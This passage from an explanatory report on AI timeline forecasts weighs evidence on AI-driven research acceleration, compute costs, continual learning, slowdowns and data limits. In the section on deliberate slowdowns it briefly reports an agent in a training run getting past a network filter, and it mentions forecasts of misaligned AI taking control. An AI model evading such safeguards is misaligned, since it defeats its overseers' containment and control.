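The six methods mostly point to 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they didn't overlap. Two of them rely on what Anthropic reported about its own staff and automation, as does one version of a third. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. All six start from a period of unusually fast progress at Anthropic, so they would all give later dates if that speed came from a one-off jump.

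February 2027 is the least convincing of the dates. The filter keeps runs that were very unlikely under the model, and these may match METR's result for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues reached no strong conclusion about why their model had failed, so whatever was wrong with it also affects this forecast. In the median run, AI had the research taste of a typical researcher by September 2026. It would then have to rival the best human teams within five months, yet METR learned that researchers at Anthropic still used AI mainly as an assistant.

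The later dates in the table are easier to defend because they require only that the recent pace continue, without further acceleration, and because they leave most of 2027 for AI to get better at judging which experiments to run. Lifland and colleagues give dates later than the filtered model's, and warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

Other forecasters who study AI risk also expect superintelligence sooner than they used to. Shlegeris now thinks there is about a one in three chance that companies will build it within a year. Greenblatt says METR's report makes superintelligence in one to two years seem much more likely.

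The forecast for 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the forecasters argue that companies should pause or slow down before building a superhuman AI researcher because companies don't yet know how to make one safe. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call in September for slower development, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. If companies acted on that call, a later date than forecast would be little evidence of whether the model was right.

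### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. By 22 November he had become less comfortable with that position and argued that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. He accepts that Anthropic has sped up but doubts that AI caused most of the speedup.

#### Chips for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training but, as Tadepalli points out, not in that used for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute from its usual level would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, with no change in how much AI helps. The doubling is only an illustration, but Tadepalli considers it extremely likely that Anthropic's experimental compute has grown faster than its earlier trend. When researchers become more productive, each has more ideas worth testing, so a sensible company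 gives them more chips.

If he is right, AI still contributed, because its help made the extra chips worth using. But a company can copy software at almost no cost, while it has to buy or rent chips, or take them from other uses. An acceleration that needs ever more experimental compute will therefore slow down when growth in the supply of chips slows.

#### Are the productivity gains plausible?

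Tadepalli also disputes the size of the gains that staff report. In his explainer, he assumed that AI made researchers seven times as fast, well below the 12-fold figure from the polls, and found that this would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. He now thinks even the sevenfold figure is implausible, because he calculates that it would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experimental compute than give up the latest AI models.

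The calculation for staff depends on λ. Losing 98% of researchers leaves one in fifty. If λ is 0.5, fifty times as many people make progress about seven times (√50) as fast, so a sevenfold increase in speed is worth as much as a fiftyfold increase in staff. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would refuse to trade 98% of their staff for a sevenfold increase in speed.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. With the same λ, a team left with 60% of its staff would need a gain of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3, to make up for the loss. The answer about computing power also implies a gain of about 1.3. In Greenblatt's model, a gain of that size speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12. Tadepalli thinks the true effect was larger,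 but not by much.

This survey is better evidence than the Slack polls because it asks what people would give up. But the comparison is with GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025 that could already write a lot of code, so 1.3 measures only the gain since then. Anthropic's acceleration happened over roughly the same period, so the figure is relevant to the recent change, but it is too low as an estimate of everything AI contributes. Researchers may also dislike saying they would trade colleagues for software. And OpenAI may benefit less from AI than Anthropic does.

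Twice the usual experimental compute would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, and the gains in OpenAI's survey would speed it up by a factor of up to 1.12. Multiplied together, Tadepalli's two factors give a speedup of about 1.4. This matches Ord's reading of the index and the comparison with other companies' models, but falls short of METR's central estimate of 2. Under Greenblatt's model, a true doubling would require another factor of 1.6 beyond the extra compute, and therefore the sevenfold gain that Tadepalli finds absurd. Either progress has accelerated less than METR thinks, or researchers gain far more from AI than OpenAI's survey suggests, or the model is wrong.

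#### Google DeepMind's recovery

Tadepalli had come to think the race was between OpenAI and Anthropic, because he believed their stronger internal models would keep them ahead. Google DeepMind's new Gemini models then caught up, even though the company's figures for research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. He takes this as evidence that help from AI does not yet determine which company progresses fastest.

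Google's recovery weakens the idea that a small lead in AI research automatically grows into a large one. It is weaker evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research, because a company that is behind can learn from what its rivals have released, and Google has enormous computing resources. Anthropic may also still have better internal models.

### What the disagreement depends on

Anthropic could publish data to settle parts of the dispute that outsiders can't resolve by improving their models. Its records would show how quickly experimental compute grew, and asking its staff OpenAI's survey questions would show whether they value AI more highly than OpenAI's researchers do. The removed evidence might also show whether 2 or 1.4 is the better estimate of the acceleration.

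Even with the same data, people would still disagree about λ and about how well extra labour can substitute for experiments. OpenAI's researchers say they would trade 40% of their colleagues for the newest AI, which implies a 1.3-fold gain in speed under Tadepalli's assumptions. The gain would be 1.5-fold with a λ of 0.8 and less than 1.2-fold with a λ of 0.3. The same amount of AI labour produces more overall progress when λ is higher and experiments hold researchers back less.

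The value of β affects whether the acceleration will continue. Suppose AI makes research labour four times as plentiful and then stops improving as a researcher. If λ and β are both 0.5, progress is twice as fast at first. But the easy discoveries run out sooner, and growth gradually returns to its old rate, leaving software two doublings ahead of where it would have been. If AI keeps improving as a researcher and λ exceeds β, progress keeps getting faster. These two cases could look the same in the first year, which is roughly how long the acceleration at Anthropic has lasted.

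METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is evidence for a low β, but METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic removed the detailed analysis. The pace in 2027 will be a better test. If AI's contribution grows and progress rises to three or four times its old rate, the feedback is probably strengthening itself. If progress stays near twice its old rate or slows while AI does more of the research, improvements are getting harder to find or experiments are slowing researchers down. Neither result would show how quickly skill at AI research carries over to other fields.

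## Why do others expect it to take decades?

People who expect superintelligence to take a long time now often mean ten to fifteen years. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median of 2040 for full automation. He had earlier forecast 2045 for the automation of remote work alone. Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%, and the two agreed that the difference was not huge.

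### Chips, power and money

AI has improved while companies rapidly increased their spending on computing, and Mother Jones notes that this growth is not certain to continue. If the computing power used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, it grows 625-fold (5⁴) in four years. If better chips mean that each dollar and each unit of electricity buys 1.4 times as much computing as the year before, they provide a gain of about 3.8-fold (1.4⁴) over the same period. Spending and power would still have to grow about 163-fold.

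If a training run cost $1 billion and drew 100 megawatts in 2026, its 2030 successor would therefore cost $163 billion and draw 16 gigawatts, about the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $100 billion a year in July 2026. A company can also train for longer or give one run a larger share of its existing chips, but it can't keep increasing either for many years.

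If spending grows more slowly, the same increase in computing power takes longer.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in computing power | Time to a 625-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 5-fold | 4 years |
| 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 6 years |
| 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 12 years |
| None | 1.4-fold | 19 years |

A delay of decades would require investment to nearly stop growing, which might happen if AI companies' revenue disappointed investors. It would also require that better algorithms not compensate for the slowdown. Erdil doubts that they would compensate enough, and puts the chance of a software-only singularity within three years, which would need no extra chips, at 10–20%.

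#### The price of reinforcement learning

Ord argues that the newest ways of using computing power are also the least efficient. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares two of them, using a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. When o1 reasoned for longer before answering, using 100 times as much computing per answer, its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computing for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising it from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much.

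He then estimates how much more compute reinforcement learning alone would need to produce a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each jump between GPT generations used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier research suggests that getting the same gain by using more compute per answer takes about 1,000 times more. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as that, six rather than three, so his estimate is a million times more.

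Companies could afford the first increases because they started with little reinforcement learning. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount, which is 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning had reached equality with pretraining in its Grok 4 model by July 2025. To multiply Grok 4's training compute by a million, xAI would need a million data centres the size of its current one, which has 200,000 chips, and five years of the world's electricity production.

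Longer reasoning has a different drawback, because it adds to the cost of every use of the model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord calculates an hourly cost by dividing what the AI costs to run on a task by the time a person would need for it. A human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its most economical task length, but $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, which it failed half the time. Ord warns that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, so the true costs may be several times lower. If hourly costs do rise with task length, AI will be able to do tasks of a given length some time before people can afford to use it widely for them.

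#### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that long reasoning is expensive at first but argues that the cost soon falls. The price of a given level of capability drops very roughly 5–10-fold each year, as chips improve and smaller models learn to imitate larger ones. In April 2025 one OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the FrontierMath problems. By December a newer one needed 5 million for the same result, at about a third of the cost. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, o3's $350 an hour would fall below the engineer's $120 within six to eight months, so the expense would delay wide use, but not by decades.

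Epoch AI also thinks Ord's figure of 10,000 is based on too little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computing axis of its chart, and Ord estimated slopes from a few points. In one experiment at a much smaller scale, changing the algorithm more than doubled the gain from extra reinforcement learning. If large models improved as much, reinforcement learning would be about as efficient as longer reasoning, and Ord's factor of a million would become 1,000. At fivefold growth a year, a 1,000-fold increase would still take over four years, compared with nearly nine for a million-fold increase.

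Ord's argument is therefore strong evidence that reinforcement learning can't keep improving models through scale alone, and weaker evidence that AI progress as a whole will slow. He wrote in October 2025, when he thought pretraining had stalled, and Mythos has since come from a much larger training run than earlier models. But Epoch AI's prices come mostly from benchmarks, where small models trained to imitate others do unusually well, and Epoch acknowledges that these models seem more brittle elsewhere. Ord expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027, so the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't refute him.

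### Abilities that models lack

Some critics think more computing power would not be enough, because current models are missing something that people have. They disagree about what it is.

#### Learning on the job

A new employee may be little use in the first month but very valuable after a year, because they have learned what the boss dislikes and which mistakes matter. A language model does not improve in this way, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. It can read notes from earlier work, but that is not the same as having practised the job. In June 2025 Patel called this lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that companies would not solve it within a few years.

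Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains why companies can't simply keep training the model as it works. A network stores everything it has learned across the same weights, so training it on something new overwrites some of what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The human brain avoids it partly by storing new memories quickly in one region, the hippocampus, while another, the neocortex, changes gradually. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, agreed with Patel that the problem was a major obstacle.

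Amodei thinks models' lack of continual learning may not matter much. In February 2026 he told Patel that what a model learns from the text in front of it falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*). He gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His colleague Sholto Douglas had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. In late November, Patel still described it as something models lack.

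Patel has nevertheless changed his forecast. His median date was once 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

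Patel (2026) still holds his original objection. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize Problem but can't edit his videos. But he now expects AIs, rather than human researchers, to find the missing ability. He thinks that within a year of automating their research, companies could make as much progress as they made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

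The speed of progress in mathematics persuaded him. Models went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving famous open problems in 2026, mostly by persisting and by combining ideas from different fields. Patel argues that the same strengths are useful in AI research, because a company needs to know only whether a change makes training more efficient, not why. His example is the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Researchers published it in 2017, but Douglas argues that they could have invented it two years earlier.

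This argument works only if a search of that kind can find a way for AI to learn on the job. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that most of the work in AI research is turning a vague goal into a score that a system can't cheat. Patel replies that developers could score a learning method by how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen. They would then know when a method worked, but they would still need ideas for methods to try. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for more than 35 years without finding a full solution. Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. If continual learning needs an idea of that sort, automating today's research might not bring it much closer.

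#### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. In his view, an intelligent machine needs a world model, which predicts how a physical situation will change and how an action would affect it. Text describes little of this, because writers leave out what every reader knows from experience.

LeCun often supports the argument with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, comparable to all the text used to train a large language model. From that data, almost none of it text, the child has learned how objects fall, break and fit together. Raw bytes are a crude measure, though, because successive images of the same room contain little that is new.

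LeCun has not changed his mind about language models, but he objects to the method more than the date, and he has spoken of human-level AI within several years if developers use a different approach. Critics of GPT-2 in 2019, including LeCun, also pointed to failures of reasoning and common sense that later language models largely overcame. Physical understanding may be harder, but even Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots that can do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. AI could also automate AI research, which happens on computers, before it could do physical work such as repairing a boiler.

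#### Reliability

LeCun has also argued that small errors accumulate. If a model makes a mistake at each step with probability e, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. To complete tasks with ten times as many steps at the same success rate, a model must therefore make mistakes about a tenth as often per step.

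The formula assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. If it corrects nine out of ten mistakes, an error rate of 1% has the same effect as one of 0.1%. Models now revise their own work, which helps explain why time horizons have grown so fast. The slow growth of OpenAI's horizon at 80% success suggests that models still fail to correct many mistakes on real research tasks.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected AGI to take about a decade, partly because agents were unreliable. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that he called agents "slop" in October 2025 and, within two months, "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". This reversal about how useful agents are to programmers makes his ten-year estimate look less secure, but he could consistently hold both views, since a tool can transform programming and still need a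 programmer to supervise it.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has changed his position least. He has long argued that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data and need to be combined with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* (2026). In September 2026 he disputed that the newest models were AGI. Companies have partly adopted his proposal by letting models run programs and proof checkers. If such combinations keep improving, AGI could arrive sooner than Marcus expects, even if he is right about the limits of neural networks on their own.

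### The pace of the outside world

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades even if the technology improves quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. To gain more, they had to redesign the building and reorganise the work around many small motors, which took about forty years. Hospitals, courts and banks also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and someone is legally responsible for them.

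According to Antena 3, Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, said in January 2026 that the "enormous inertia" of the real world would delay complete social change. He also said that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like *AI 2027* to come true.

However, slow adoption does not imply slow progress in capability. A company could build a superintelligence before most hospitals had adopted even the previous year's model. Recursive self-improvement depends mostly on adoption within AI companies, which need no regulator's permission to change how their researchers work. Patel reports that during the summer of 2026, the heaviest 10% of users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of AI a day to more than $7,000. Slow adoption by banks or law firms is therefore weak evidence that superintelligence will arrive late, although it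 is good evidence that economic effects will lag.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger where AI needs the outside world to learn. Developers of self-driving cars could not collect all their experience in a laboratory, so they had to put cars on public roads, show that they were safe, and use the new data to expand the service gradually. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however quickly AI designs the drug. Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate, who might learn faster than anyone but has never led a law firm through a recession. Thousands of copies can pool their experience, but none can have experienced events that haven't happened yet. He thinks such a system could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to match senior staff, depending on the job.

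Developers are testing how far current AI is from managing such work. 80,000 Hours describes experiments with simulated vending machines and with a real café and shop, where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It considers the gap between tidy and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

If superintelligence includes the ability to run organisations, this question is about capability as well as adoption. The delay may be short if experience in a simulator or from millions of users can replace years on the job. Otherwise, AI could surpass every AI researcher years before it surpassed the best chief executives, and it would meet Bostrom's definition later than the AI Futures Project's research milestone.

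### A deliberate slowdown

All these arguments concern what is possible, but companies or governments may also choose to go slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic did so briefly in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning in August. The company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks during the summer.

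Pauses of a few weeks hardly affect forecasts measured in years. In October, METR still found progress at Anthropic to be about twice its earlier rate. Some people want much longer delays. In September, Amodei asked for outside evaluators within AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. The same month, the American politicians Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar published a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (listed in the reading list of The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, 2026). Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe "Plan A", a proposal from Kokotajlo's group for roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, and stress that it is not a prediction.

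Kokotajlo's forecasts show why people who want a slowdown often leave the possibility of one out of their forecasts. He told Patel that misaligned AI would probably be in control within a couple of years "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies". The forecast is meant to show what happens if nobody acts. If it included the chance that people heed the warning, the danger would look further away. Political decisions are also hard to predict from data about models, so a conditional forecast keeps the technical estimate separate from a guess about governments.

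Including political risk can move a median by years. The forecaster from the first section had a median of 2030. If that forecast assumed no slowdown, adding a 30% chance that governments agree in 2027 to prevent superintelligence for ten years would reduce the chance of arrival by any date in that decade to 70% of what it was. The new median would be the date when the original forecast reaches 50 ÷ 0.7, or about 71%, which happens during 2036. That is six years later, with the same assumptions about the technology.

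Whether 30% is reasonable depends more on politics than on AI research. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, and companies that stop alone risk being overtaken. But Mowshowitz considers collective action by companies or governments possible, and more incidents like those of 2026 would make it more likely. A slowdown could also delay superintelligence by less than its planned length if it ended early or did not cover every country.

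## Why might training on human data cap capability?

The case for late dates rests mostly on costs, missing abilities and politics. A separate argument is that models trained on human writing will stay near human level however much computing power companies buy. People who argue this may be making any of three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that pretraining rewards a model for matching people, so even perfect training would only produce a match. The second is that human text records what people already know, so discoveries have to come from somewhere else. The third is that the supply of human text is finite, so companies may run out of it.

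### A perfect imitator repeats people's mistakes

Averaged over a large body of text, the pretraining penalty of −log p is called the cross-entropy. It has two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of the human text + divergence of the model from it.

The entropy is how unpredictable people's next words would be to someone who knew exactly how often each continuation occurs. No model can reduce it. Training can lower the divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies and is zero only when they match. The best possible model therefore reproduces the human distribution.

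Suppose 70% of the people who write about some question give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one.

| How often the model gives the right answer | Average penalty | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.61 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 1.03 |

The most accurate model in the table has the worst score, and further pretraining on the same text would push its error rate back towards 70%.

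*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version. In its setup, each question goes to one of several experts at random, and a model that can learn any pattern trains on unlimited data from them. The model that minimises cross-entropy gives each answer as often as the experts do on average, so its expected score is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best expert's. If three experts score 90, 60 and 30, the model's expected score is 60.

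Few people defend this as a limit on real systems. Zhang and colleagues proved it while showing that a model can exceed it by choosing its most likely answer instead of answering in proportion to the probabilities. That works when experts make different mistakes. In the 70–30 example, most writers make the same mistake, so this method would make the model worse, giving the wrong answer every time.

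The average that limits an imitator depends on the text it is continuing. A model predicts each token from the text before it, so a perfect imitator continues a forum argument as forum users would and a physics paper as physicists would. If only 5% of physicists get a question wrong, the imitator will get it wrong 5% of the time when continuing a physics paper. Developers can therefore raise the limit from the average person to the average specialist by making the model continue text that specialists would write. Training on demonstrations of good answers has a similar effect.

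#### How close are models to perfect imitation?

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in November 2026, reports models' log-perplexity (cross-entropy per token) on code from the company's own codebase that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the newest models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives the correct next token has risen from 37% to at least 45%.

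We can't tell from these numbers how much of the remaining penalty is divergence. If the entropy of the code is 0.75, the newest models imitate the people who wrote it almost perfectly, but if it is 0.4, they are still far from doing so. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges the lowest achievable value is unknown. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, so he must think the minimum is lower than that.

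Pachocki also says OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems, which the average writer in the training data can't do, once the company moved to a model at about 0.76. But these models are not pure imitators, because after pretraining they go through reinforcement learning, and they reason at length before answering. Pachocki thinks these later steps mostly draw out abilities that pretraining has already created. If he is right, learning to predict people produces abilities that most of those people lack. If the later steps add the abilities, the mathematics results provide little evidence about imitation.

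### Human text contains only what people already know

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) mainly argues that even a perfect imitator of the best scientists might be unable to go beyond them. David Silver worked on DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding the field of reinforcement learning. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently, but think imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman intelligence in many important subjects, because new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people understand and have written down.

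Silver and Sutton imagine an AI system trained on the thinking of earlier periods. With human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and with reasoning from 300 years ago, in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by making predictions, running experiments and changing their principles when the results didn't match. Silver and Sutton argue that a system that can't do this, however sophisticated, becomes an "echo chamber" for existing knowledge.

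The history is a better argument about physics than about mathematics. A body of text can imply things that nobody has written down. If one paper reports that a drug lowers the level of some protein, and another reports that the protein makes a disease worse, together they suggest a treatment that neither paper proposes. Mathematicians need no new measurements, and Patel attributes much of AI's success with famous problems in 2026 to combining ideas from different fields. But combining existing ideas would not reveal the mass of a particle that nobody has measured.

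#### Judges who miss a good idea

Silver and Sutton see another limit in the stage of training where people rate a model's answers. A rater usually judges a plan before anyone has tried it. If a plan is better than it looks, raters will mark it down, and the model will learn to avoid it. Silver and Sutton call the result an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. This limit is somewhat higher than the limit on imitation, because raters can reward answers they couldn't have written themselves.

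They propose rewarding an AI for the actual results of its actions instead of the results a judge expects, and they call such rewards "grounded". A health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials-design system from measurements of strength. People can still provide grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and saying whether it was good, but an expert's guess from reading the recipe would not count.

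They want three other changes to go with this:

- An agent should keep learning over months or years, where current models mostly handle short, separate conversations.
- It should act through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through text.
- It should be free to reason in ways that don't resemble human language, partly by learning a world model.

Silver and Sutton's main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

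Mathematics is an easy case because the checker gives quick, consistent results. In other fields, a grounded reward can be slow, and it can measure the wrong thing. Silver and Sutton suggest carbon dioxide levels as a reward for a system working on climate change, but those levels respond over years and to thousands of causes at once. A tutor that maximises exam results may teach tricks for passing exams. To avoid rewarding the wrong thing, Silver and Sutton propose letting users report how satisfied they are and adjusting the mix of signals accordingly, so that a little human judgement guides a lot of independent learning. That brings back some of the human judgement they wanted to avoid, though users would be judging results they had experienced.

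#### The argument in 2026

Both have since founded companies based on this argument. Silver left Google DeepMind in late 2025 to start Ineffable Intelligence, which he says will build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company was worth $5 billion by September 2026. Silver made the same case at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum. Physics World quotes him as saying that giving AI the knowledge people already have "doesn't really answer the deepest question", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

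Sutton runs a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting, the main obstacle to continual learning, "totally curable".

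Both founders expect superhuman AI but argue that human data can't produce it. If they are right, superintelligence would be delayed mainly if companies kept relying on that data. Both also have a financial interest in the argument. According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix...*, Karpathy disagrees and considers improving language models a legitimate path. He compares them to ghosts distilled from human writing, unlike animals, which grow up through experience.

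### Human text may run out

Silver and Sutton also wrote that companies had used, or would soon use, most of the high-quality text that could still improve a strong model. This claim concerns the supply of text, so it would hold even if human text contained everything a superintelligence needed to know. The standard estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers mostly at Epoch AI that was later revised with figures for 2024. It compares the stock of public human text with the amount that companies train on.

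| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Web pages in Google's index | 250 billion (100 billion to 1.2 trillion) |
| Plain text on an average page | 7,000 bytes |
| Text per token | 4 bytes (2 to 5) |
| Raw stock in 2024 | 510 trillion tokens (130 to 2,100 trillion) |
| Share good enough to train on | 10–40% |
| Gain from training on the same text several times | 3- to 5-fold |
| Effective stock | About 400 trillion tokens |

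Multiplying the first three central figures gives about 440 trillion tokens. The published estimate of 510 trillion is higher because it comes from a simulation that uses the whole range of each input. The adjustments for quality and repetition nearly cancel. If a fifth of the text is good enough and repetition makes it worth four times as much, the effective stock is about 410 trillion tokens (0.2 × 4 × 510 trillion).

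The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow 40-fold in a little over four years, by 2028. Villalobos and colleagues combine this projection with another based on computing power. In an efficiently trained model, data grows with the square root of computing power, so 100 times more computing power goes with ten times more text. Their median date for using up the stock of text is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Companies that train smaller models for longer, to make them cheaper to run, would use it up about a year earlier.

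Errors in the estimated stock matter less than its wide range suggests. If the true figure were ten times higher, 2.4-fold annual growth in data use would consume the difference in about two years and eight months. Private messages and closed social media platforms might delay the date when data run out by a year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy, and much of the writing is poor. Paying people to write more would not help much either. Ten million people typing all day, every day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

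In 2026 The Next Web still gave the range as 2026 to 2032, but now put the stock of text at around 300 trillion tokens. It reports that companies have been buying second-hand books and cutting them up to scan text from before 2022, when machine-written text became common. It also reports that Chinese developers are running short of Chinese-language text sooner.

Villalobos and colleagues think companies will probably get round the data shortage, and they don't conclude that progress will stop in 2028. In 2023, Amodei put the chance that a lack of data would stall progress at only 10%. Continued progress depends on how well the substitutes for human data work.

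#### Using the same text again

The easiest substitute for new text is repetition. Villalobos and colleagues rely on experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained models on the same text many times and found that repetition could make up for a cut of up to 75% in the amount of text. The model learns less from each pass than from the one before. Repetition can make a dataset as useful as one at most 3 to 15 times its size, and reaching the top of that range would take far more passes than the one to four that were typical. The effective stock of 400 trillion tokens already includes this gain, so companies can't count on it again after 2028.

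#### Text written by models

Models can also write their own training text. By 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But in 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse, producing more uniform and less realistic text with each generation. This effect is known as model collapse.

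When models learn from other models' output, rare subjects can disappear while common ones survive, even if no model makes an error. Suppose a collection has 1,000 sentences, one of which mentions a rare bird. A model learns exactly how often each subject appears and writes 1,000 new sentences, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of the new sentences mentions the bird is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. No later model can bring the bird back once it is gone, so the chance that it has disappeared rises to about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten.

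Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that model collapse depends on discarding the old data. According to The Next Web, they found no collapse when developers added synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it. In the example, every later model could still learn from the original sentence about the bird. Developers have no reason to delete the human text they already have, so model collapse is a weak argument for a limit on capability. It is a better argument for keeping records of which text people wrote, since new web text increasingly mixes human and synthetic writing.

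A model trained on synthetic text can avoid collapse without improving. If a perfect imitator answers a question wrongly 70% of the time, a second model trained on its answers will do no better. Synthetic text helps when something filters out the wrong answers. A program can do this in mathematics, programming and games, which is why Villalobos and colleagues find synthetic data most promising there and less certain elsewhere.

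Developers already use synthetic data on a large scale. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a synthetic dataset of about 10 trillion tokens for its Nemotron models. Sutton calls this move "just a big mistake". He argues that nobody can synthesise data about other people's minds, and that any simulation of the physical world leaves out nearly all of it. He also objects that somebody has to choose what to generate, which reintroduces human judgement. The Next Web points out that these objections are weakest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

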